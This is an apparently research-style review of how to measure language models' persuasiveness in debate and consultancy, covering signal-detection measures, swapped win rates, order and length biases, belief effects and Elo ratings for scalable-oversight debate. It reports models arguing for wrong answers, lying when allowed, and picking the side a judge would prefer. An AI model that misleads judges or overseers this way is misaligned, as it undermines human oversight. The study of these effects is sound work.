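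One receiver might accept 50% of right arguments and 20% of wrong ones, while another accepts 80% and 50%. Both tell right arguments from wrong ones equally well (d′ = 0.84), but the second accepts arguments more readily (its criterion is −0.42, compared with 0.42 for the first). Given equal numbers of right and wrong arguments, the first would flip 35% of the time and the second 65%.

Subtracting h from b would also give both receivers the same score, 30 points, but only because their criteria are mirror images. A more reluctant receiver with the same d′ might accept 20% of right arguments and about 5% of wrong ones, a gap of 15 points. Its gap would be smaller because it is more cautious, even though it is equally good at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

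The same measures can describe speakers if the receiver stays the same. A speaker that lowers c makes the receiver more likely to accept its arguments whether or not they are right, while raising d′ helps the receiver tell right arguments from wrong ones. Of these measures, the change in c comes closest to capturing persuasive skill separately from accuracy. A raw flip rate combines that change with the change in d′ and with how often the speaker was right.

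In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 14 AI models acting as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers held the answer fixed and added or removed an explanation supporting it, usually written by GPT-5.4 mini. Of the 180 proposed answers in the main set, 84 were correct and 96 were not.

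| Share of answers accepted, average of 14 judges | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.7% | 87.4% |
| Incorrect answers | 57.6% | 70.3% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether correct or wrong. The criterion fell by an average of 0.39, while d′ showed no clear change. Overall accuracy dropped by less than two points, because the additional correct answers the judges accepted nearly offset the additional wrong ones. Someone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the explanations had little effect.

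Two controls suggest that the explanations had their effect because they supported the specific answer. Generic text that only resembled an explanation moved the criterion towards rejection by 0.08, and an explanation borrowed from another question moved it by 0.95 in the same direction. Explanations rewritten with 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective on average than the plain versions. Individual models differed, though. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it read explanations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly responded to their content.

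Cai and colleagues also object to flip rates whose denominator depends on what the receiver did beforehand. In their example, one judge correctly rejects 80 wrong answers, and an explanation reverses 40 of those verdicts. Another judge rejects only four, and an explanation reverses two. Both have a flip rate of 50%, but the first judge accepts 20 times as many additional errors. Cai and colleagues prefer to divide by all the wrong answers, which conflicts with the rule of counting only the cases in which a change was possible. The better denominator depends on the question. Dividing by possible changes measures how easily an argument moves a receiver that at first rejected the wrong answer, while dividing by all wrong answers measures how much damage the argument does.

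Signal detection also helps interpret an attempt by Hao and colleagues to reduce conformity. They gave a prompt encouraging independence to the fifth of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Among these agents, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. We would expect this pattern if the prompt had raised the agents' threshold for yielding without improving their judgment, although the fall in beneficial adoption was only borderline significant.

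The method assumes that impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. One pair of rates can't test this assumption, because it yields a d′ and a c whether or not the assumption holds. Testing it requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings. A rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which can easily occur in small groups, makes z infinite. The usual fix is to add half a case to each count. The estimates are also imprecise. On 1,000 questions, speaker B in the example has 120 chances to argue for a right answer and 320 to argue for a wrong one, so its d′ of 0.84 has a margin of error of about ±0.27.

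### Sorted changes in groups of mixed strength

Few experiments with models of unequal strength report all the counts that these comparisons need. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* comes fairly close. In its experiments, teams of three models solved logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies, or a spy who may do either. The models discussed one character at a time, and the researchers recorded whether each model began the round in the majority and whether it was right.

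Models that began in a correct majority stayed right in over 97% of cases. Results varied much more among models that began in a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended the round with the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time in one of its teams. The study takes this as a sign that weaker models defer to the consensus.

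The models did not have equal opportunities to recover from a wrong majority. A team with a wrong majority doesn't necessarily include a model with the right answer, since all three can be wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also had different teammates from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its recovery rate varied between teams. A stronger model may also work out the right role by itself, which a control without peers would have revealed. The 31-point gap is therefore not an upper bound on any particular quantity, and comparing the models as receivers would require a count of the cases in which a teammate was correct.

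The same study estimated how much each kind of change contributed to the final score. Recoveries from a wrong majority were rare but had the largest positive weight, which grew as the puzzles got bigger. These weights measure how much a change affected the team's score, not how likely a speaker was to cause the change.

Wynn and colleagues found more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right in their groups of small models. They appear to count both as shares of all answers, and on that scale an accurate model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. A model that starts out 80% accurate, then changes 10% of its right answers to wrong and 30% of its wrong answers to right, loses eight percentage points and gains six. Harmful changes outnumber beneficial ones even though the model corrects wrong answers at three times the rate it abandons right ones. Shares of all answers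 show whether discussion helped the group, which in many of these groups it did not, but they can't show that wrong arguments were more persuasive than right ones.

They did find, as Hao and colleagues did, that models were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely to as more agents agreed with it. The size of the effect varied by model and subject. On school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers far more often than either the strongest or the weakest model, so susceptibility did not simply rise or fall with accuracy.

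In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), small models debated whether a student's solution was correct. They could see the reference answer, so reaching the right verdict took little more than comparing the two. Still, when three copies of Qwen3-4B debated, a correct agent gave way to its peers' wrong reasoning in 35% to 40% of the cases in which the copies initially disagreed. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate at which wrong agents gave way to correct reasoning. Accuracy fell only from 87.8% for the model alone to 87.0% after debate, so either disagreements were rare or corrections made up for most of the losses.

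Laddha and colleagues report only the final accuracy for teams of different models. Qwen3-4B scored 84.5% when it debated with two weaker models, 3.3 points lower than it scored alone. Unresolved debates went to a majority vote, so the weaker models may have persuaded Qwen3-4B to abandon correct verdicts or outvoted it.

Disagreements between two models are much easier to analyse on yes/no questions, because a receiver that is wrong always faces a speaker that is right. Vamosi used this set-up with Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 and found that debate changed wrong answers to right ones far more often than the reverse. However, the second model read the first one's answer before giving its own. If it would have answered differently but adopted the first model's answer, the exchange counted as immediate agreement and was left out of the table of changes. A complete table requires each model to give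 a first answer before seeing the other's.

### What equal correctness leaves unequal

All of these rates describe questions on which models disagree, and such questions are harder than average. In the main experiment by Hao and colleagues, a single GPT-4o agent was right on 75.1% of all the questions but 36.9% of those on which the group disagreed. In Vamosi's experiment, about a quarter of the questions about counterfactuals led to a dispute, compared with 7% of the simplest type. A receiver's rates on these questions may not reliably predict how it would respond to a wrong argument about something it knows well.

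Models also make many of the same mistakes. Laddha and colleagues found that the best three-judge panel drawn from their top five judges scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their errors. In Vamosi's experiment, the two models agreed immediately on 93% of the simplest questions and about 75% of the counterfactual ones. If their errors were independent, their accuracies would imply agreement of about 86% and 58%. Shared errors probably explain part of the difference, and the second model quietly yielding to the first could explain the rest. Shared errors reduce the number of usable cases and leave a sample of questions on which the two models' knowledge or reasoning happens to differ, so two other models would produce a different sample.

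The most serious problem is that answers matched on correctness can still come with arguments of different strength. When A and B speak only to each other, their cases in a given row never come from the same questions, since each model argues for right answers on questions the other missed. The few questions that B, the weaker model, gets right and A misses may be confusing but easy to explain once someone has seen the point, or B may have guessed luckily and given poor reasons. Wrong answers also differ in how easy they are to defend, because a strong model's errors are often tempting, while a weaker model also makes obvious mistakes.

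A difference within a row can therefore come from the speaker's skill, the answer it had to defend, or the difficulty of the question. Using a third model as the receiver helps somewhat. In the example, A and B are both right on 48% of questions, and whenever the third model is wrong on one of these, both can argue for the same answer to the same receiver. But these are mostly the easier questions, and they can't be used to measure how well either model defends an error. On the 8% of questions that both get wrong, A and B may choose different wrong answers if there are more than two options. The experimenter therefore usually has to assign the wrong answer if both models are to defend the same one on the same question.

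## What does assigning the answers control for, and what does it leave?

When the experimenter decides which answer each model defends, a model's accuracy no longer affects how often it argues for the right answer. In the usual design, the experimenter gives each debater one of two candidate answers to a question, and a judge decides the debate. The two models then swap answers and debate the question again, so each defends the right answer once and the wrong answer once.

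Assigning answers also reduces the number of questions needed, because every question supplies a case of each kind for each model. The 290 cases of each kind in the earlier example take 290 questions instead of as many as 2,400.

### Win rate and swapped win rate

The standard definitions come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Over N questions, debater A's win rate is

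w = (number of questions on which the judge picks A's answer) / N.

This depends on which answers A happened to receive, since some are easier to defend than others. The swapped win rate removes that advantage by averaging over both assignments:

swapped win rate = ½ × (w₁ + w₂),

where w₁ is A's win rate under the original assignment and w₂ its win rate after the exchange. Khan and colleagues call A more persuasive than B if A's swapped win rate is above one half, on the assumption that debaters perform equally well across all questions.

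The table shows A's win rate in four invented cases. In the first, A and B argue equally well. In the other three, A argues better, which doubles its odds of winning any debate.

| | Equal skill, one answer easier | A better, answers equally easy | A better, one answer easier | A better, one answer much easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defends the easier answer | 80.0% | 66.7% | 88.9% | 97.4% |
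| A defends the harder answer | 20.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| A's swapped win rate | 50.0% | 66.7% | 61.1% | 53.5% |

Without swapping the answers, A's win rate in the first case could be 80% or 20%, depending on which answer it was assigned. Swapping gives the correct 50%. In the other cases, swapping correctly puts A ahead, but A's margin above 50% shrinks from 16.7 points to 3.5 as the answers become more lopsided, because the judge increasingly picks the easier answer regardless of who defends it. A swapped win rate near 50% can therefore mean that the debaters are equally skilled or that the answers were so lopsided that skill made little difference. For the same reason, swapped win rates from two different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

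Swapped win rates also depend on how the wrong answer is chosen. Khan and colleagues used the wrong option that human readers had marked as most tempting, partly because their debaters often conceded when assigned a weaker one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, picked a wrong option at random. A random option is more likely to be obviously wrong, which would push swapped win rates towards 50%.

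### Order, turns and length

Swapping the debaters' answers does not balance the order in which the judge reads the arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Llama-3.1-8B picked the correct statement 83.3% of the time when the argument for it came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. With either judge, a debater whose arguments always came first would win about 70% of its debates against an equally good opponent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for either position.

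A judge can also be sensitive to order without favouring one position overall. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges of legal disputes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the party presented first in 43.5% of trials, which is not quite a statistically significant bias, yet reversing the order changed the winner in 18.1% of trials. Across the judge models, reversal changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. In almost all cases, the order of the arguments caused much more variation than the same judges showed when deciding without any arguments.

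Khan and colleagues had the judge read every debate twice, once in each order. Kenton and colleagues also tried both orders and found that this reduced the variance of their results but did not change the averages, so they recommend randomising the order. Random order is enough for comparing two debaters over many questions, but not for deciding who won a particular debate, because a single reading can't show whether the verdict would change if the order were reversed. These precautions are still needed with better judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger judge models had smaller biases towards position and length but still had them.

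People may be sensitive to order too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the 22-point gap could partly reflect differences in how hard the stories were.

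A related choice is whether the debaters take turns. In a simultaneous debate, neither debater sees the other's argument for a round before writing its own. In a sequential debate, the second debater sees the first one's latest argument before replying, and has the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured this advantage. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates, alternating who opened, so with an unbiased judge the second debater should have won about 145. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain. The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, which paired the strongest debater with one of the weakest.

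Kenton and colleagues measured how accurate the judge was, not which debater won, and found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debates. This result doesn't rule out an advantage for the second debater, even a strong one. They assigned the right answer to the first or second position at random, so such an advantage would help the right answer in half of the debates and hurt it in the other half, which could leave accuracy unchanged.

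Researchers can correct for order in a simultaneous debate by showing the judge the same arguments in the opposite order. They can't do this with a sequential debate, because the replies would come before the arguments they answer. Carro and colleagues therefore ran each sequential debate again with the other model opening. This gives each model the second debater's advantage once, but both models have to produce new arguments, so the two runs differ in more than order.

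Speaking first can also be an advantage. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied free discussions in which three models took turns for four rounds and then voted. Moving the strongest model from last place to first, with the same models and questions, increased its influence on the final answer. The first message in a free discussion can shape what the other models come to think, whereas debaters with assigned answers are not supposed to change their minds. The direction of the bias depends on the format, so no fixed correction will work for every format.

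Length also needs a control. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, a GPT-4-Turbo judge favoured the longer arguments, even when they were of lower quality. Claude 2.1 sometimes overshot the requested length by 70 words, so Khan and colleagues asked for 100 words and discarded any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. This limit stops a model from winning by writing more, but it penalises a debater whose answer takes longer to explain. Swapping the answers makes the two debaters share that disadvantage equally.

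### What the judge would have said anyway

A debater can win by defending the answer the judge already preferred. Asking the judge the question without a debate controls for this, as the no-peer control does for flip rates.

In Khan and colleagues' study, this baseline was 48% correct for model judges and 60% for people, who had to guess about a story they hadn't read. After debates between the most persuasive debaters, accuracy rose to 76% and 88%. With two options, 48% is no better than chance, so the model judges could hardly have favoured the correct answers before the debate.

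Baselines are much higher when judges can work out the answers for themselves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before the debate and 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Reporting only the later figures would credit the debaters with right answers that the judges already had. Claude changed its answer in only about 12% of cases. It abandoned about 10% of its right answers and corrected about 18% of its wrong ones, though the second rate is based on just 28 wrong answers.

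A high baseline leaves debaters less room to differ. Kenton and colleagues found smaller differences between debaters on questions that the judge could attempt unaided than on questions about an article that only the debaters could read. They suggest that the judge relied more on the debaters when it couldn't read the article. Swapped win rates would therefore make skill seem to matter less on the first kind of question than on the second.

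For a baseline, researchers can question the same judge before and after the debate, or use a separate run without the debate. Using the same judge shows which verdicts changed, but giving an answer before the debate might make the judge less likely to change it. A separate run avoids this problem, but shows only how the average changed unless the researchers match the verdicts question by question. The baseline shows how much the debaters persuaded the judge, but researchers can rank two debaters by swapped win rate without it, since both defend the judge's preferred answer equally often.

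### Assigned answers and chosen answers

Outside an experiment, models usually argue for answers they have reached themselves. Kenton and colleagues compared this situation with assigned debate in July 2024, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater. They asked it each question directly to infer which side it would have chosen, then went back to the assigned debates and treated the debater arguing for that answer as the one that had chosen. That answer was correct on 88% of questions about an article, 84% of questions without one (in mathematics and logic, for example), and 71% of questions that included images.

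These percentages show how choice brings accuracy back into the win rate. If p is the share of questions on which a debater chooses correctly, its win rate with chosen answers is

p × (win rate when right) + (1 − p) × (win rate when wrong).

Suppose the judge sides with the truth in 70% of debates, whoever defends it. A debater that chooses correctly 88% of the time will win 65.2% of its debates, and one that chooses correctly 71% of the time will win 58.4%. They argue equally well, so their swapped win rates would both be 50%. The 6.8-point gap comes entirely from choosing the right side more often.

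When two models argue for assigned answers and then swap them, neither is right more often than the other, so the persuasion rate estimates how well each one argues. This is the relevant rate for someone worried that a model could talk others into whatever it was told to defend. When the models choose their own answers, being right is part of the reason a model prevails. The rate measured this way is more useful for predicting how much influence the model would have when it joins a group.

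Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that calculating the chosen rate from a model's accuracy and its assigned win rates would underestimate how convincing its mistakes are. They also tested consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant defended a wrong answer, the judge did worse if it was one the consultant would have chosen. When the consultant defended a right answer, limiting the experiment to answers it would have chosen made little difference to the judge's accuracy.

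Kenton and colleagues suggest that this happens because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is also more likely to be misled. They did not measure difficulty separately. Alternatively, a model may defend a wrong answer better when it would have given that answer itself. The act of choosing can't be the cause, because the consultant was assigned its answer in every run. But the questions it would have answered wrongly are also the ones it finds hard, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of belief.

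### Does a model argue equally well for either side?

If a model argues better for what it believes, then two debaters assigned the same answer can still be unequally matched, because one may believe it and the other may not. Carro and colleagues tested for this effect using 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Of these, 250 were moral scenarios and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

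The researchers asked each of four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) every question five times and took the model's most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its position, which left 145. "Belief" here means a stable answer, not necessarily a conviction like a person's. The selection favours questions on which all four models had firm positions, so the effect of belief may be smaller on ordinary questions.

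In the simultaneous debates, every pair of models argued both sides of each question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged each debate in both orders. With six pairs, this gave 24 verdicts per question. The sequential debates were less balanced. One model chose its side and the other took the remaining one, then the second model chose first. If they preferred opposite sides, each model defended the same side both times.

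In the simultaneous format, o3 won 80% of the time against Gemini, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude. Claude won 63% of the time against Gemini and 56% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 56% of the time against Gemini. Carro and colleagues also converted the results into ratings, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| | Simultaneous debates | Sequential debates |
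|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

They then rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its own belief and debates in which it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when defending their beliefs, but the gap varied. In the sequential debates, o3 and Claude had almost the same rating when defending their beliefs, but Claude's rating fell much more than o3's when it had to argue the other side. Most of o3's overall lead over Claude in that format therefore came from debates in which at least one of them was arguing against its belief.

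In consultancy, where there was no opponent, models also won more often when defending their own beliefs, whether they had chosen the position or been assigned it. Being allowed to choose is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

The side a model chooses to defend is a poor guide to what it believes. Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues described the judge to the model as someone who would probably disagree with it, such as a vindictive person inclined to vigilante justice. The models then often chose to defend the position this judge would prefer. Without a description of the judge, they rarely departed from their beliefs. A debater told to win may choose the side it expects the judge to prefer, so researchers who want to know what it believes have to ask it separately, as both Carro and Kenton did.

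### Belief, or the judge's own opinion?

The judge probably had prior beliefs about the questions, so these results do not establish that models argue worse against their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues told the judge to be objective but did not ask for its answers before the debates. In the simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on average, regardless of which debater defended that side. The researchers took this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs substantially affected its verdicts.

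If the judge tends to share the debaters' opinions, belief will appear to make them more persuasive. One scenario asks whether a courtroom judge should accept a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. The model's belief was that the bribe should be refused, and the debate's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, would very likely have agreed. A debater arguing for the bribe would be arguing against its own belief, against the debate judge's opinion, and for a position that is hard to defend to almost anyone. Having the debaters swap sides makes this fair to both, but sorting the results by belief brings the imbalance back.

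A judge's opinion can easily be strong enough to produce such an effect. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same debates with different instructions about what it believed. It chose the correct statement after 93.4% of debates when given a true general belief about the topic, and after 8.1% when given a false one. The debates slightly strengthened whichever belief it started with.

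The judge's consistency also limits what the win rates can show. When the judge picks its usual side in every verdict, two debaters who exchange sides win equally often, so only the other 15.5% of verdicts can separate them. Even if the stronger debater had won all of those, the winning rates in the six pairings would average 65.5%. The published rates average 64%, so the stronger debater would have had to win nearly all of them, with almost none lost to chance. The published rates therefore probably exclude ties, as the significance tests did. Those tests used only 185 decisive results from 870 comparisons (six pairings on 145 questions). A win rate of 80% among decisive results would be evidence that o3 argued better than Gemini, but it wouldn't mean that o3 could win 80% of debates on questions like these.

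Another finding makes it less likely that the models argued badly against their beliefs. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat more often rated the argument against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Arguments for the model's belief were slightly less likely to attack the opponent.

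Carro and colleagues call this a paradox, since the arguments rated higher won less often. They suggest that defending something one doesn't believe may take more effort, as lying does for people, and produce a more elaborate case. A simpler explanation is that the unpopular side of a question needs a more careful defence and still usually loses. If so, the quality ratings and the win rates are consistent, and the lower win rates come from the judge's resistance to the position. The ratings are still only one model's opinion of isolated arguments, and an argument can be clear and well supported without answering the point that matters in a debate.

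The published prompts for the sequential debates told debaters to convince the judge with the opposing personality, but the actual judge had no such personality. Arguments against the model's belief were often written for someone who already agreed with them, which may have made them less suitable for a neutral reader.

Experiments with people have not found that models are consistently less persuasive when they argue against what they would normally say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several leading models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower people's belief in the theories. Arguing against a theory was not consistently more persuasive, although it produced more of the very large changes in belief. These models would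 presumably have rejected most of the theories if asked. However, they had no opponent to expose weak points, so the result doesn't rule out a disadvantage in debate.

Jones and colleagues also assigned positions to a model, on physics, probability and logic questions with definite answers. The model was more persuasive when it argued for the truth, but only with participants who had been confident in their first answer. When the model stated an answer without arguing for it, true and false answers were equally persuasive. The advantage of the truth therefore seems to depend on conversation, where participants can question the model's reasons. The model had difficulty defending some of the false positions coherently. But these results concern whether a claim was true, and the model may have had trouble with false claims because they are hard to defend rather than because it disbelieved them.

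The missing comparison is between two debaters who defend the same side of the same question when only one of them believes it. The side would then be equally easy to defend for both, and the judge would be equally inclined to accept it. Each pair also needs to debate some questions on which their beliefs are reversed, or a difference in skill could be mistaken for an effect of belief. Carro and colleagues' design could supply such cases wherever the models disagreed.

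### Should belief count as part of persuasiveness?

Even if such an experiment found that models argue better for what they believe, the swapped win rate would give that advantage equal weight for every model. A debater with a definite position on a two-answer question argues for it in one debate and against it in the other, however accurate the debater is. Belief can still affect how well a model argues, though, and the average doesn't show by how much. Two models can have the same swapped win rate when one argues equally well for either side and the other argues very well for its own position and poorly against it.

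Accuracy also affects the comparison if researchers split the results by whether the debater was assigned the right answer. Of the two models from earlier, one answers 80% of questions correctly and the other 60%. The more accurate model agrees with its assigned answer 80% of the time when that answer is right and 20% when it is wrong. For the other model, the figures are 60% and 40%. Suppose agreeing with the assigned answer raises a debater's chance of winning by ten points, and both models face the same opponents. This would widen the gap between win rates with right and wrong answers by six points for the more accurate model and two points for the other. The more accurate model would seem especially good at defending right answers, but only because it agrees with them more often.

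To measure how well a model can argue for any answer, researchers should control for the advantage of defending an answer it believes, by comparing debaters that both believe or both disbelieve the answers they defend. To predict a model's influence in ordinary discussion, they should include that advantage, because the model will mostly be defending its own answers there. To assess manipulation on someone else's instructions, they should use the score from debates in which the model argues against its belief. On that score, o3 was well ahead of Claude in the sequential debates, although the two were almost level when each defended what it believed. A single average would hide this difference, so it is better to report both scores, along with the judge's answers before the debate.

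## What does an Elo score for a debater measure?

A swapped win rate compares two debaters. To compare many at once, researchers give each debater a persuasion rating, chosen so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one debater beats the other. Khan and colleagues adapted this method from chess to debates between language models.

### From win rates to ratings

Suppose debaters 1 and 2 have ratings E₁ and E₂. The predicted swapped win rate of debater 1 is

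w = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400)),

or, solved for the gap between the ratings,

E₁ − E₂ = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)).

The fraction w / (1 − w) is the odds of winning, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Lead in points | Predicted swapped win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had a rating of −60 when each submitted the best of 16 drafts of each argument. The 201-point gap predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 76% of their debates.

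Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every debater's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so researchers choose where to put zero. Khan and colleagues gave Claude 2.1 without any extra help a rating of zero, whereas the four ratings published by Carro and colleagues average zero. A score of 110 in one study therefore can't be compared with a score of 110 in the other. The scale factor of 400 is also a convention, inherited from chess. Kenton and colleagues used 500, so a 100-point lead on their scale predicts a win rate of 61.3% instead of 64.0%. Multiplying their gaps by 0.8 converts them to the usual scale.

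The same model has another name in statistics, Bradley-Terry. It gives each competitor a positive strength γ and sets the probability that 1 beats 2 at

γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂).

Substituting γ = 10^(E/400) turns this into the Elo equation. Taking natural logarithms gives a third version, the easiest to calculate with, in which the log-odds of winning equal the difference in skill, s₁ − s₂, where s = ln γ. One unit of skill is about 174 Elo points.

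Researchers usually calculate debaters' ratings after all the debates are over, rather than updating them after every game as in chess. They choose the ratings that best predict the observed win rates. Khan and colleagues minimised the squared error of the predictions. Kenton and colleagues maximised a likelihood instead, because they found that this worked better with few games.

The Elo model makes the strong assumption that one number per debater is enough to predict the odds between any two. If A beats B at odds of two to one, and B beats C at two to one, then A must beat C at four to one. The model doesn't allow those odds to change because of how A's and C's styles interact, or because A has a particular weakness against C.

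### Twenty debaters and one reading task

Khan and colleagues' debaters could quote from the stories, which the judge had not read, and a tool marked each quotation as genuine or not for the judge. The 20 debaters were versions of four models (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3) with different amounts of help. Some wrote several drafts of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Others revised their drafts after another model criticized them.

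Running all 190 possible pairings would have cost too much, so the researchers held a Swiss tournament, which matches competitors with similar records. Each debater played four matches. Each match covered 291 questions under both assignments of the answers, and the 40 matches produced 80 win rates. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, and the researchers then had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts.

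Most pairs of debaters never met, including the two in the 76% example, so that prediction comes from chains of matches linking them through other debaters. The most similar match that was played suggests the prediction is about right. GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts beat GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight drafts in 75% of debates, averaged over the three judges.

The published results can also be used to test the rule that odds multiply. They include nine sets of three debaters in which each debater played the other two. In one set, Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts beat the four-draft version 55.6% of the time, and the four-draft version beat a version that used criticism 58.7% of the time. Multiplying the odds predicts that the 16-draft version would beat the version that used criticism 64.0% of the time, and it won 63.1%. Across the nine sets, with GPT-4-Turbo judging, the largest error was under four percentage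 points, so a single number per debater works well for this task and this pool.

### Separate ratings for right and wrong answers

An overall rating averages over debates in which the debater defended the right answer and debates in which it defended the wrong one. Khan and colleagues also estimated a separate rating for each role. If R₁ is debater 1's rating when right and W₂ is debater 2's rating when wrong, then

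win rate of 1 when right = 1 / (1 + 10^((W₂ − R₁) / 400)).

A debater's correct-answer advantage is R − W. If two debaters play only each other, their results determine only the average of their two advantages. With three debaters that have all played one another, each debater's advantage can be calculated.

Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues took this as evidence that telling the truth is easier than lying, at least on these questions.

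There is a direct link between this advantage and the judge's accuracy. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, skill cancels out and the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − W) / 400)).

The 76% accuracy that model judges reached with the most persuasive debaters corresponds to an advantage of 200 Elo points. Khan and colleagues also ran debates between copies of the same debater on a separate set of 400 questions, and accuracy again rose with the debater's rating. This is good evidence that the trend was not limited to the tournament's 291 questions.

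The correct-answer advantage depends on more than how persuasive the truth is. Some debaters conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, probably because their training had encouraged honesty. A debater that always conceded in this position would have an enormous advantage without arguing for right answers any better. Khan and colleagues recommend optimizing debaters for rating rather than judge accuracy, because a concession raises accuracy but makes the debater lose.

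Part of the advantage also comes from the quotations. Judges were less accurate when debaters had to argue without them, and stronger debaters used more genuine quotations. A poor choice of evidence by the side with the right answer contributed to 67% of human judges' wrong verdicts in debates. A rating on this task largely measures how well a model finds and uses passages in a story.

### Debaters and single advisers

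A high rating in debate is weak evidence of what a model can do without an opponent. Khan and colleagues also tested consultancy, where a single model argues unopposed. Choosing the most persuasive of many drafts made consultants better at convincing the judge, but the gain was larger when they defended wrong answers, so judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. In debate, judge accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive.

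Later experiments with people have found the same contrast between debate and consultancy, though not the effect of optimisation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single consultant. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people judged statements about little-known technologies. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not improve with a consultant.

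| Judges | After debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People, Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% |
| Models, Khan and colleagues | 76% | 54% |
| People, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| People, *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | 57.6% | 48.8% |

An opponent can point out a missing quotation or a false claim that a judge who sees only one side often wouldn't catch. Someone worried about a model that talks to people with nobody arguing back would need a rating based on consultancy.

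### Does the advantage grow on other tasks?

Kenton and colleagues repeated the rating exercise on several kinds of task with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with a choice of four drafts. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged a sample of 512 pairings spread evenly over the tasks. The researchers treated each debater as two players, one that always argued for the correct answer and one that always argued for an incorrect answer.

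The correct-answer advantage was positive for every debater, but it did not clearly grow with the overall rating. It seemed to increase slightly on questions about an article hidden from the judge and showed no clear trend on questions the judge could attempt unaided. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found. These results weaken the case that the advantage grows with rating, but five debaters are too few to establish a trend or rule one out.

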